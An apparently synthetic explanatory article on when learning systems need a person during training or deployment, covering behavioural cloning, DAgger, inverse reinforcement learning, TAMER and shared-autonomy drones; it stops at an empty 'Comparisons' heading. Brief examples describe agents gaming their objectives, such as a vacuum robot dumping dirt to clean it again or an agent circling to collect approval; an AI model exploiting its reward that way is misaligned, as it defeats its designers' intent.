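# Human Input at Training Time and at Test Time: Learning from Demonstration, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning and Shared Autonomy

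## What does it mean to need a person at training time or at test time?

People often help shape how drones, robot arms and software agents behave by demonstrating a task, scoring attempts, correcting mistakes or sharing control. Methods differ in when they need this help. Some need a person only during training, and the machine then works alone. Others produce a machine that needs its user every time it runs, however much training it has had.

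Two drones illustrate the difference. In *Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards*, Wei, Ragbir and colleagues (2025) trained a small drone to fly between rows of fruit and nut trees, where the canopy weakens GPS signals. A pilot steered it left and right along six rows while an autopilot held its height and speed. A neural network learned to reproduce the steering from the camera image and the drone's own motion. The network then steered while the pilot took over whenever a crash looked likely, and the researchers added those corrections to the data and retrained the network. After three rounds, the pilot's recorded steering totaled about 35 minutes. The drone could then fly whole rows by itself, including one in a walnut orchard where it had never been, though the pilot still had to step in at some spots in a denser almond orchard.

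Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an assistant for a drone that had to land on a small pad with its camera facing a particular object. The object was chosen at random for each flight from a red chair, a grey chair, some styrofoam boards and a door, and the experimenters told only the human pilot which it was. The assistant had little trouble finding the pad and landing on it, but it needed the pilot to turn the drone so that its camera faced the right object every time.

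(The orchard drone is a slightly unusual member of its field. *HyperDrone* (2026), a paper on training flight controllers in simulation, describes imitation of human demonstrations as a dominant method for robots in general but much less common for drones, which more often imitate an expert policy that had extra information.)

### The basic terms

The terms used to compare such systems, including those that learn in other ways, come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, here the program that flies the drone. The *state* is the situation at a given moment. Reddy and colleagues described it with ten numbers: the drone's position, velocity, angle and angular velocity, and its horizontal distance from the pad. An *action* is one of the options open to the agent at each step. Their drone had 18 actions, each combining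 one of six movements (left, right, forward, back, down or hovering) with one of three turning options (clockwise, anticlockwise or none). An *episode* is one complete attempt at the task, which here ended when the drone landed, left the area or used up its 30 seconds.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. Researchers write it $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *reward function* $R(s, a, s')$ scores each step from a state $s$, through an action $a$, to the next state $s'$. In the camera-pointing task one part of the reward was a coded formula that penalised distance from the pad at every step. The other part came at the end: a large bonus for landing on the pad with the camera on the right object, or a large penalty for a crash. The agent tries to make the total, called the *return*, as large as possible:

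$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a landing bonus of 100 ten steps ahead is worth about 35 now. Many methods estimate $Q(s, a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the agent's policy from then on. An agent with good estimates of $Q$ can act well by picking the action with the highest estimate.

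Learning from demonstration, the approach used for the orchard drone, can work without a reward function. Wei and colleagues instead trained their network to match the pilot's steering on the recorded images as closely as possible.

An agent may observe only part of the state. In *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (Adang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a drone flew courses through two gates using three or four recorded demonstrations of each course. It completed a simple loop ten times out of ten and a figure-eight eight times out of ten. Both failures happened because different parts of the figure-eight look alike to the camera. The drone repeated a section once, and once it finished through the lower gate instead of the upper. A longer record of the flight so far can help with this kind of confusion, but it would not help the camera-pointing drone, because only the pilot knows the missing fact.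 Something the task depends on that the user knows but the agent cannot observe is usually called *private information*.

*Training time* is the period in which learning changes the policy. *Test time* is the period in which the trained agent does its task, which engineers call deployment when the agent is in real use. According to *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), drone controllers typically learn offline and then stay fixed in deployment, which makes the boundary easy to find. The distinction does not depend on location. The orchard drone's correction flights took place among real trees, but they count as training because the pilot's corrections were used to train the next version of the policy.

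### How Reddy, Dragan and Levine drew the line

In the related-work section of their 2018 paper, Reddy and colleagues distinguish needing a person at test time from needing one during training. In *shared autonomy*, the user's input and the agent's own control combine during the task, so the agent has to interpret the user at test time. In *human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning*, a person gives feedback, advice or corrections while the agent learns, and the finished agent operates without that person. Their examples of the second include Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER, a framework for shaping an agent with a trainer's feedback, and its neural-network successor, Deep TAMER. They also place learning from demonstration in this second group, along with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward function that a person's behaviour appears to pursue. They write that such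 methods "generally" need the user in training and not at test time.

Their reason concerns the agent's information much more than its skill. Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning suits tasks in which the agent has access to all the relevant information, including the goal, and only lacks a reward function or would learn faster with guidance. A person can provide the reward or guidance during training and is not needed afterwards. In shared autonomy as they studied it, only the user has some of the relevant information, so the agent will keep needing input however well it has learned to fly.

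*Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning* (Reddy, 2018), an account for general readers, gives the example of a pilot who is tracking a herd of animals from the air and switches attention to one that unexpectedly looks injured. The training data could not have included that priority because the pilot had not formed it yet.

The distinction between needing a person at training time and at test time is more a description of two kinds of problem than a discovery about algorithms. Reddy and colleagues deliberately left the target object out of the agent's state. If they had entered it before take-off, the agent might well have managed the whole flight on its own, but someone would still have had to enter the target for every flight.

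### Four combinations

Needing a person in training and needing one at test time are separate matters, and working systems exist for every combination of the two.

Reinforcement learning from a coded reward does not need a person at training time or at test time. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone from Delft University of Technology whose control network learned in simulation from a reward formula with weighted terms, including ones for progress, gates and crashes. In Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament, using only its own camera and motion sensor. The team still wrote the reward, trained six networks with different trade-offs between speed and reliability, and recalibrated the camera after crashes and repairs. But the control policy did not learn from a pilot's flying or ratings, and it took no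 pilot's input during the race.

An agent can need a person at test time even if no person took part in its training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022) built an assistant that helps a pilot land a drone on one of several platforms. Training with real pilots would have taken too long, so they used simulated pilots that varied in speed, aggressiveness, proficiency and willingness to go along with the assistant. They then tested the assistant with 28 people flying a real drone, averaging its commands with the pilot's. The participants' success rate was 51.4% without the assistant and 98.2% with it. The assistant still needs a pilot at test time because only the pilot knows which platform to land on.

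| | No person needed at test time | Person needed at test time |
|---|---|---|
| **No person needed in training** | Racing drone of Bahnam and colleagues: learns from a coded reward in simulation, then races alone | Landing assistant of Backman and colleagues: learns with simulated pilots, then helps real ones |
| **Person needed in training** | Orchard drone of Wei and colleagues: learns from a pilot's steering and corrections, then flies rows alone | Camera-pointing drone of Reddy and colleagues: starts in simulation, learns further from a pilot's flights, then still needs the pilot |

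Moving a system between the rows of this table seems easier than moving it between the columns. Backman and colleagues replaced real pilots with a program during training and still got a useful assistant. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) reports a similar result for a drone that learned to fly a loop in simulation from preferences, meaning judgements that one attempt is better than another. It made little difference whether a human annotator or a program supplied the preferences, and both versions flew the loop on a real drone without further tuning. For a new manoeuvre, a vertical figure-eight, the researchers used only human preferences. The need for a person during training is weaker than it looks even in the bottom-right cell. In one of the 2018 simulations, an assistant trained with no pilot helped a slow-reacting simulated pilot about as well as one trained with that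 pilot.

No such substitution works for the right-hand column. A simulated user can replace a pilot during training, but its input at test time would not reveal which platform the actual pilot wants.

### Input, supervision and evaluation

A person may be present while an agent runs for reasons largely unrelated to what the task requires. *Input* is something the agent needs to do the task, such as which object to face. *Supervision* is an optional safeguard in which the agent carries on unless a person watching stops or overrides it. *Evaluation* is the developers' measurement of how well the agent does.

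These are easy to confuse because one action can serve several of them. The orchard pilot had a transmitter and could take control of the drone at any time, which is called an *intervention* or takeover. During the training rounds, interventions produced data. On later flights, they kept the drone out of the branches and were also used to measure performance. Wei and colleagues counted each intervention as a failure and compared controllers by the average distance they flew before one. They also tracked the *intervention rate*, which fell below 10% on the training rows after three rounds. A controller's score therefore depends partly on how cautious the pilot is. The researchers shuffled the controllers during training so that the pilot did not know which one was flying. This guards against favouritism, but an overly cautious pilot would still make every controller look worse. A *no-takeover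 evaluation*, in which nobody may intervene, measures the agent's performance on its own, but some drones will be broken in the process.

In the camera-pointing study, an experimenter pressed a button at the end of each episode to record whether the camera faced the right object. The press measured the result and also helped determine the reward from which the agent learned. Both uses differ from the pilot's turning of the drone, which the agent needed to complete the flight.

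*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a causal test for distinguishing input from supervision in a system that is already running. The test is whether the process would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person is a "gate". If it would, and the person could only have stopped or changed it, the person is a "switch". The driver of an autonomous car can be both a gate for the destination, which the car cannot set itself, and a switch for the driving, which the car does by default while the driver watches. Baum and Laux read Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, as a demand for a switch.

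The test is a good one, but it also counts cases where only a rule makes the person necessary. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate because nothing takes effect without it, but if the rule requiring it were dropped, the agent could do the same job with nobody there. The camera-pointing drone would still need a person even if no rule required one. The almond orchard is a third kind of case. The drone there needed a pilot because its policy was not yet good enough at dodging dense branches, not because the pilot had information about the task that the policy lacked. More training might have fixed this.

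### Why "human in the loop" is ambiguous

The phrase "human in the loop" covers nearly everything above, so using it does little to specify when or how a person is needed. Baum and Laux point out that computer scientists apply it both to an annotator from whom a learning system repeatedly requests labels and to a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The annotator supplies training data, while the manager supervises at test time and may never intervene.

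In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) identify a further ambiguity about who is in charge. They compare a system that recommends videos with one that advises a physician. People may correct the recommender, but it takes in their feedback and decides what to show. In the medical example, the physician wants to prescribe oral steroids for a knee injury, and the AI suggests reconsidering because the patient has diabetes. The physician may change the prescription or reply that the acute pain has to come first. Either way, the physician decides, and would keep treating patients without the AI. Natarajan and colleagues would reserve "human-in-the-loop" for the first kind of system and call the second "AI-in-the-loop".

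They want two names for practical reasons. Accuracy is a fair measure of a system that decides by itself, but for one that advises a physician, it can fail to show whether patients do better, which is the goal. The physician's interpretation of the advice also becomes a source of bias. Either kind of system can also contain the other. In their driving examples, the AI plans a route with little human input, while a person drives through dense city traffic with the AI's help.

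Who decides and when the person is needed are different questions. The human-in-the-loop category of Natarajan and colleagues includes both people who label training data, who are not needed after training, and people who confirm the transactions that a fraud detector flags while it is in use. A system in which the AI decides may therefore or may not need a person once training is over. Shared autonomy can be hard to place in either category. In the 2018 drone study, the pilot had control while pressing a key and the agent flew the drone otherwise, so control could switch several times within 30 seconds. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes similarly mixed control in software agents that carry out multi-step tasks, where people step in selectively, typically because of risk, uncertainty or a policy.

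Reddy and colleagues used "human-in-the-loop" in two ways within a single paper. In their related-work section, human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning trains agents that afterwards operate independently of the user. But their own algorithm, "human-in-the-loop deep Q-learning", produces an agent that needs its user on every flight. Both uses are defensible, since a person takes part in the training either way. A reader who sees the phrase in a paper's title therefore has to look at the task to find out whether the trained agent can operate without a user.

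## What do learning from demonstration and inverse reinforcement learning take from a person?

Reddy and colleagues classed learning from demonstration and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as methods that generally need a person during training but not afterwards. Both start with recordings of someone doing the task. Learning from demonstration, in its simplest form, turns the recordings into a policy. IRL turns them into a reward function, and the agent then looks for a policy that scores well on it. This difference matters most when the environment changes after training.

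### Behavioural cloning

The simplest form of learning from demonstration is *behavioural cloning*, which treats imitation as supervised learning, meaning training on examples that come with the right answer. The person supplies $N$ pairs, each made up of a state $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the person took in it. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, set out the rest of the procedure. The developers choose a form for the policy, often a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. They choose a loss $\ell$, which measures how far the policy's action is from the person's. Then they adjust $\theta$ to make the average loss as small as possible:

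$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i), a_i\big)$$

For steering, the loss can be the squared difference between the pilot's command and the network's. If the pilot steered 0.3 to the left and the network's output is 0.1 to the left, the loss on that example is 0.04. For a choice among separate actions, such as which button to press, a common loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$, which is small when the policy assigns the person's action a high probability.

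Fitting a policy to a pilot's recorded actions requires no reward function, model of the environment or trial and error. Once the pilot leaves, the agent has only the policy's parameters. These encode what the pilot did in the recorded states but not why, so the agent has no measure of its own success.

A policy trained to copy a demonstrator also copies the demonstrator's faults. As one remedy, Gammelli and colleagues describe ranking the recordings by return and training only on the top few percent. The ranking requires a reward function, which developers often lack.

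A different problem arises if the demonstrator had information that the recordings omit. Suppose a pilot sometimes turned the camera-pointing drone left toward a chair and sometimes right toward a door, and nobody recorded which was the target. Training with a squared loss would pull the cloned turn toward the average of the two, so the camera would face neither. The developers can instead label each recording with its goal $\omega$ and train a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, \omega)$. Gammelli and colleagues expect such a policy to perform better on goals that were not in the recordings. The policy must still be given $\omega$ on every run.

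### Why small mistakes add up

Supervised learning normally assumes that the examples in training and in use come from the same distribution. Cloning breaks this assumption because the policy's own actions help determine which states come next. A drone that drifts slightly toward the trees gets a camera image unlike most of the pilot's recordings. Its next command is then likely to be worse, which can take it further off course. Researchers call this *compounding error*, and they call the mismatch between the recorded states and those the agent reaches *covariate shift*.

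Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Suppose the task takes $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, in the states the demonstrator visits, the cloned policy picks a different action with probability $\epsilon$. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of the clone and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the demonstrator, then

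$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2$$

$T$ is squared because the learner is expected to make about $\epsilon T$ mistakes along the demonstrator's path, and in the worst case each one spoils all the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$.

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost can be as high as $0.001 \times 100^2 = 10$, out of a possible 100. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be $\epsilon T = 0.1$. An agent that goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each step and never gets back on track is a less extreme case than the bound. On average, it would spend about 5 steps off course in a run of 100, but about 368 in a run of 1,000, even though the policy is equally accurate in both. Testing a clone only on short runs could therefore badly mislead a person about how it will do on long ones.

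### How DAgger keeps the person in training for longer

The obvious response is to record more demonstrations, but recordings of a skilled person may contain very few recoveries from mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation, that collects the missing examples. It works like this:

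1. The expert does the task, and the developers train a policy on the recording.
2. The new policy does the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels each state it reached with the action that the expert would have taken there.
4. The developers add these pairs to all the earlier ones and train another policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

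In step 3, the learner stays in control and the expert only labels. (In an optional version, the expert also chooses some of the actions, mainly in early rounds, when the learner would otherwise enter states that a better policy would never reach.) The orchard drone's correction flights closely resembled this method, except that the pilot took over instead of only labelling.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space that the kart could fall off. A human expert provided the steering. The very simple learner set the steering five times a second from a weighted sum of the colours in an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Plain cloning did not improve as the expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovering. DAgger's controller almost never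 fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. An earlier method from Ross and Bagnell, which gradually replaces the expert with a random mixture of learned policies, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings had no examples of what to do when standing against one. When the learner got stuck in DAgger's later rounds, the planner labelled those states, and the next policies learned to get out.

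The guarantee for DAgger replaces one factor of $T$ with a number $u$:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u T \epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy on the states encountered over all $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a term that does not grow with $T$. $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always get back on course within about three steps, $u$ is about 3 and the main term in the earlier example is 0.3. If a mistake can be irreparable, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning. For example, if a drone flies into a branch on step 10, no pilot can recover the other 90 steps. DAgger is therefore most useful for tasks in which mistakes are recoverable, which is only partly true of orchard flight.

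DAgger asks more of a person than cloning does. The expert cannot record everything in one afternoon and go home, since nobody knows which states need labels until the learner has reached them. Fifteen rounds of the kart game meant about 15,000 labelled images. Gammelli and colleagues describe a way to reduce the load, in which the agent estimates its confidence in each state and requests a demonstration only when the estimate falls below a threshold. But all this labelling happens at training time. The finished policy never consults the expert. (People can also intervene while an agent learns by reinforcement, which involves a reward as well as corrections.)

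### Is compounding error inevitable?

Later theoretical results on $T^2$ growth look contradictory at first. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can query the expert while it learns. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain cloning with the logarithmic loss can achieve linear growth if the expert always acts the same way in the same state. They also proved that querying the expert, as DAgger does, cannot improve on this in general.

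The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the policy. In Foster and colleagues' favourable case, the policy uses the same parameters at every step, so whatever it learns from the start of the task also helps at the end. If each step has its own policy, their bound for cloning becomes quadratic again. Most neural-network policies share parameters across steps, so the favourable case is arguably more realistic on this point.

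It also assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. That seems a strong assumption when the expert is a person, who may be reacting to a sound or a glimpse of something outside the camera's view. In their experiments, Foster and colleagues used experts trained by reinforcement learning. They trained clones of these experts for a simulated walking robot and for the Atari game BeamRider, and varied the length of the task. After scaling for length, the clones' shortfall did not grow with longer tasks, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly. They still think DAgger's practical benefits are likely real, and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain them.

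Robots pose a further difficulty because many of their actions are continuous, such as setting a joystick's position. A clone can press the same button as the expert most of the time, but it will almost never match a joystick position exactly, so a theory that counts exact matches does not apply. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. Their result covers smooth, deterministic policies, which include many simple clones, and it holds even for stable systems, in which the effects of a disturbance die away by themselves.

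The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in. Each expert's policy stabilises its own system but destabilises the other. An agent that did nothing would be stable in both systems but would imitate either expert poorly. An agent that imitates well on the recorded states must destabilise one of the systems, where small errors then grow into large ones.

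They also simulated a system of this kind, designed to be hard, in which the expert kept one coordinate at zero throughout. The standard clone drifted further and further away. Sending no commands, or random ones, gave larger errors at first, but these errors did not build up, and both ended with smaller errors than every learned policy. The simulated walker of Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions but showed no such growth, so errors do not always grow exponentially.

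Two popular robotics techniques reduced the drift. A *diffusion policy* produces each action by starting from random noise and refining it in stages. With *action chunking*, the policy chooses several actions at once, here four or eight, and carries them out before responding to the state again. Combining the two worked better than a diffusion policy alone.

Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning is enough if the demonstrations are spread widely enough across states. So a pilot who flies exactly along the centre of every row may be a worse teacher than one who wanders a bit and corrects. The kart results are consistent with this, since extra laps of good driving added almost nothing.

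### How far cloned robots get by themselves

Recent drone results are encouraging on short, well-defined courses. Adang and colleagues' drone failed on only two of its 20 flights. Both times it confused parts of the course that looked alike, which does not look like compounding error and which more skilled piloting would not have fixed. Wei and colleagues' orchard drone did less well and still needed its pilot in places among the almond trees.

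It is hard to say, even roughly, whether more recorded steering would have got the robot through the almonds. In *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, a survey of robots that grasp and move objects, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that robot learning has not yet shown a reliable scaling law. In language and vision, such laws let developers predict how much a model will improve with more data. Song and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the cost of collecting physical data and the limits of simulation. Developers of a robot trained by cloning therefore usually have to find out by trial when the person has given enough demonstrations.

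### What inverse reinforcement learning infers

IRL starts from the same recordings but aims to infer what the person was trying to achieve. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined the problem as finding the reward function that observed, optimal behaviour optimises. They began by describing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

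The condition is easy to write down. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ under the demonstrated policy $\pi$, and let $P(s' \mid s, a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the result that $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

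$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

In words, no other action leads to a better state on average. But many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere passes, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Doubling any reward that passes gives another that passes.

Gammelli and colleagues illustrate IRL with a robot that learns to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. A small made-up version shows the ambiguity. A driver chooses Main Street, which takes 10 minutes and has 2 stop signs, over River Road, which takes 14 minutes and has 6. Later, a bypass opens that takes 8 minutes and has 5 stop signs. The table gives the total reward for each route under four reward functions.

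| Reward function | Main Street | River Road | Bypass (opens later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per minute | −10 | −14 | −8 |
| −1 per stop sign | −2 | −6 | −5 |
| −1 per minute and −1 per stop sign | −12 | −20 | −13 |
| 0 for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four fit what the driver did, but they predict different choices once the bypass opens. A driver who cares only about time would switch to it, while one who minds stop signs would stay on Main Street. We can't tell from the recordings which is right, because Main Street was both faster and had fewer stop signs when they were made.

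### Matching features

Pieter Abbeel and Ng found a way to get good behaviour without settling the question. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, which are measurable quantities such as minutes and stop signs:

$$R(s, a) = w^\top \phi(s, a)$$

Here $\phi(s,a)$ lists the features of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $w$ lists their unknown weights. The expected return of a policy is then $w^\top \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the policy's expected (discounted) feature totals:

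$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Suppose the driver took Main Street on eight trips out of ten and River Road on the other two. Without discounting, the average trip took 10.8 minutes and passed 2.8 stop signs. The return depends only on these averages and the reward weights, so any policy with the same averages has the same return as the driver, whatever the true weights are. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same argument in general form. If the average feature totals differ by at most $\delta$ and the weight vector has length at most 1, the returns differ by at most $\delta$.

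The algorithm searches for such a policy in a loop. Each time, it finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to those already found. It stops when the margin is close to zero, because then no choice of weights makes the expert clearly better than all of them.

This can break down if the expert is not very good. There may be no weights that rank the expert above the alternatives, in which case the procedure can return the useless answer $w = 0$. Gammelli and colleagues describe a later method, *maximum margin planning*, that penalizes violations of this ranking instead of forbidding them, and so can still find informative weights. The choice of features is a more basic limit. If the driver avoids a road because of a school and "passes a school" is not on the list of features,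 matching the driver's minutes and stop signs does not guarantee that the learned route will avoid schools.

### The maximum-entropy model

People do not always choose the best option, and many mixtures of routes can have the same feature totals. *Maximum-entropy IRL*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, deals with both. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions) that match the demonstrator's feature totals, it picks the most random one. This avoids building in preferences for which there is no evidence. Where actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a trajectory $\xi$ with feature totals $f(\xi)$ is

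$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{e^{w^\top f(\xi)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\xi'} e^{w^\top f(\xi')}$$

Better trajectories are exponentially more likely, but worse ones still happen. Where outcomes are partly a matter of chance, the formula also includes the probabilities of the state changes. The method then chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out, the direction in which to adjust the weights is simply the demonstrated feature totals minus those that the current weights predict. For $m$ demonstrations $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_m$,

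$$\nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big( f(\xi_i) - \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}[f(\xi)] \Big)$$

In the driving example, weights of zero make the two original routes equally likely, which predicts an average of 12 minutes and 4 stop signs per trip. The driver averaged 10.8 and 2.8, so both weights should go down. The fit is exact when Main Street has a probability of 0.8, or four times that of River Road. The routes differ by 4 minutes and 4 stop signs, so this requires

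$$-4\,(w_{\text{minutes}} + w_{\text{stops}}) = \ln 4$$

The two weights must therefore add up to about −0.35. This sum determines how strongly the driver prefers Main Street and rules out the all-zero reward, but it doesn't determine how much of the preference is about time and how much is about stop signs. A reward that puts the whole −0.35 on minutes fits the data as well as one that splits it evenly, and the two rewards still give different results for the bypass.

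More trips with the same choice of roads would not help. The driver would have to choose between roads that trade one feature against the other, such as a fast road with many stop signs and a slow one with few. So the useful contribution from a person in IRL is again variety, here in the choices the person faces.

### What a learned reward adds when the surroundings change

Suppose Main Street closes. A cloned policy has learned to turn into Main Street from data with no examples of a barrier there. An agent with a reward function and an up-to-date map can choose the best remaining route without a new demonstration. It maximises the same expected return under new transition probabilities.

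The same applies when the learner's body differs from the demonstrator's. Gammelli and colleagues point out that the expert's best policy may be wrong for a robot with different capabilities, while the reward may still describe what both should aim for. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes a similar argument about transferring the reward to another agent, including one whose environment contains some states that the demonstrator's did not.

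This advantage depends on the agent having a model of its new surroundings or a chance to practise in them, because it needs one or the other to re-optimise. The exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues also applies to IRL methods that learn from recordings without further interaction with the environment. They note that knowing the system's dynamics can, in principle, avoid the problem. Much of IRL's robustness therefore comes from the model or the practice, while the reward defines the goal. Without either, there may be little reason to prefer IRL to cloning.

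Re-optimising also makes a wrong reward more dangerous. A faulty clone tends to become erratic in unfamiliar states, while an agent with a faulty reward can be entirely competent at the wrong thing. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot is rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. A designer wrote that reward by hand, but an inferred reward can go wrong in the same way.

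Suppose River Road and the new bypass both run past a school that the driver wanted to avoid, but the agent inferred a reward for speed alone. The agent would behave perfectly on the old roads. After the bypass opened, it would drive past the school on every trip and score higher than before on the reward it inferred. A passenger would probably object on the first morning, which would give the agent the evidence it was missing, but it would not get that evidence if it drove with nobody on board.

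Testing on familiar roads before the person leaves would not catch this, because all the candidate rewards lead to the same actions there. The developers could instead keep several rewards that fit the demonstrations and look for situations where they lead to different actions, which would at least show where another demonstration would be useful. Other approaches keep the person involved while the agent works. Some systems use the same kind of inference during a task to work out the user's current goal, and in cooperative IRL the agent is still learning the reward from the person as they act together.

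## How does a person take part in human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning?

In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the task itself and a person responds, whereas in learning from demonstration the person shows the agent what to do. The person can rate the agent's behaviour, judge which of two attempts was better, or briefly take over the controls. Ratings give the agent a model of the trainer's approval, comparisons give it a fitted reward function, and takeovers give it a store of corrected experience, all of which it can use after the person stops.

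### Ratings

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, learns from approval and disapproval alone. Knox and Stone (2011), in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe how it works:

1. The agent acts while a trainer watches, with one button for approval and one for disapproval. Several presses count as stronger feedback.
2. The program matches each press to what the agent had just done, allowing for the trainer's reaction time.
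3. From these examples it fits a function $\hat{H}(s, a)$, which predicts how much the trainer would approve of action $a$ in state $s$.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval, $\arg\max_a \hat{H}(s, a)$.

When the trainer leaves, $\hat{H}$ stops changing and the agent goes on choosing by it.

The agent doesn't maximise a return in step 4, because the trainer's approval already takes the future into account. An ordinary reward scores a single step and leaves the agent to work out the consequences. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a weak car has to get up a hill, and every step earns a reward of −1 until it reaches the goal, so good and bad moves earn the same reward at the time. A trainer who sees the car back away from the hill to get a run-up can approve immediately, knowing that the run-up will help. Approval is therefore more like $Q(s, a)$, which also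 includes future rewards, although approval is noisier and arrives slightly late. An agent that added up approval as if it were reward would count the future twice. It might even learn to circle through a spot where the trainer tends to approve, much like the vacuum robot with its dirt.

Knox and Stone's experiments give this view some support. They tested four ways of combining a fitted $\hat{H}$ with an agent that also learned from an ordinary reward. Adding a multiple of $\hat{H}$ to the reward helped in Mountain Car but made no significant difference in Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The two methods that did best on both tasks used $\hat{H}$ only to influence which actions the agent tried, without changing how it learned from the reward. But these are small problems, and the approval model for Cart Pole came from one of the researchers.

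The two were combined because TAMER agents typically learn faster than agents with an ordinary reward but plateau at lower performance. In the combined methods that worked best, the influence of $\hat{H}$ shrinks over time, so the trainer speeds up early learning and the agent then improves further using the task's own reward.

### A simulated trainer

Not every task has a reward that can take over so smoothly. In *GUIDE* (2024), Zhang, Ji and colleagues instead trained a second neural network to replace the trainer. The trainer moved a mouse pointer over a window to give a continuous rating at every step, and the system added this rating to the game's own reward. Meanwhile, the second network learned to predict the rating from the state and action. After ten minutes the trainer stopped, and the network supplied the ratings for another ten.

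Fifty people with no experience of the tasks gave feedback to agents learning to bowl, find treasure in a maze and catch an opponent at hide-and-seek. In the best case, ten minutes of feedback led to a success rate 30% higher than the same kind of reinforcement learning achieved without it. Training lasted only 20 minutes, so the result shows faster early learning but gives little evidence of how well the agents would eventually have performed.

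GUIDE treats ratings as rewards, although Knox and Stone's results are evidence against doing so. Treating them as rewards is practical because almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can then use them. The games' own rewards were sparse, so the frequent extra feedback may have helped more than the double counting hurt.

The simulated trainer depends on the stronger assumption that a person's rating is a fixed function of the state and action. Zhang and colleagues point out that people's criteria often change during training. A trainer might praise an agent for any movement toward the treasure in the first minute but expect a direct route by the tenth. A network fitted to all ten minutes of ratings mixes these standards, and it cannot raise them further after the person leaves.

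### Comparisons

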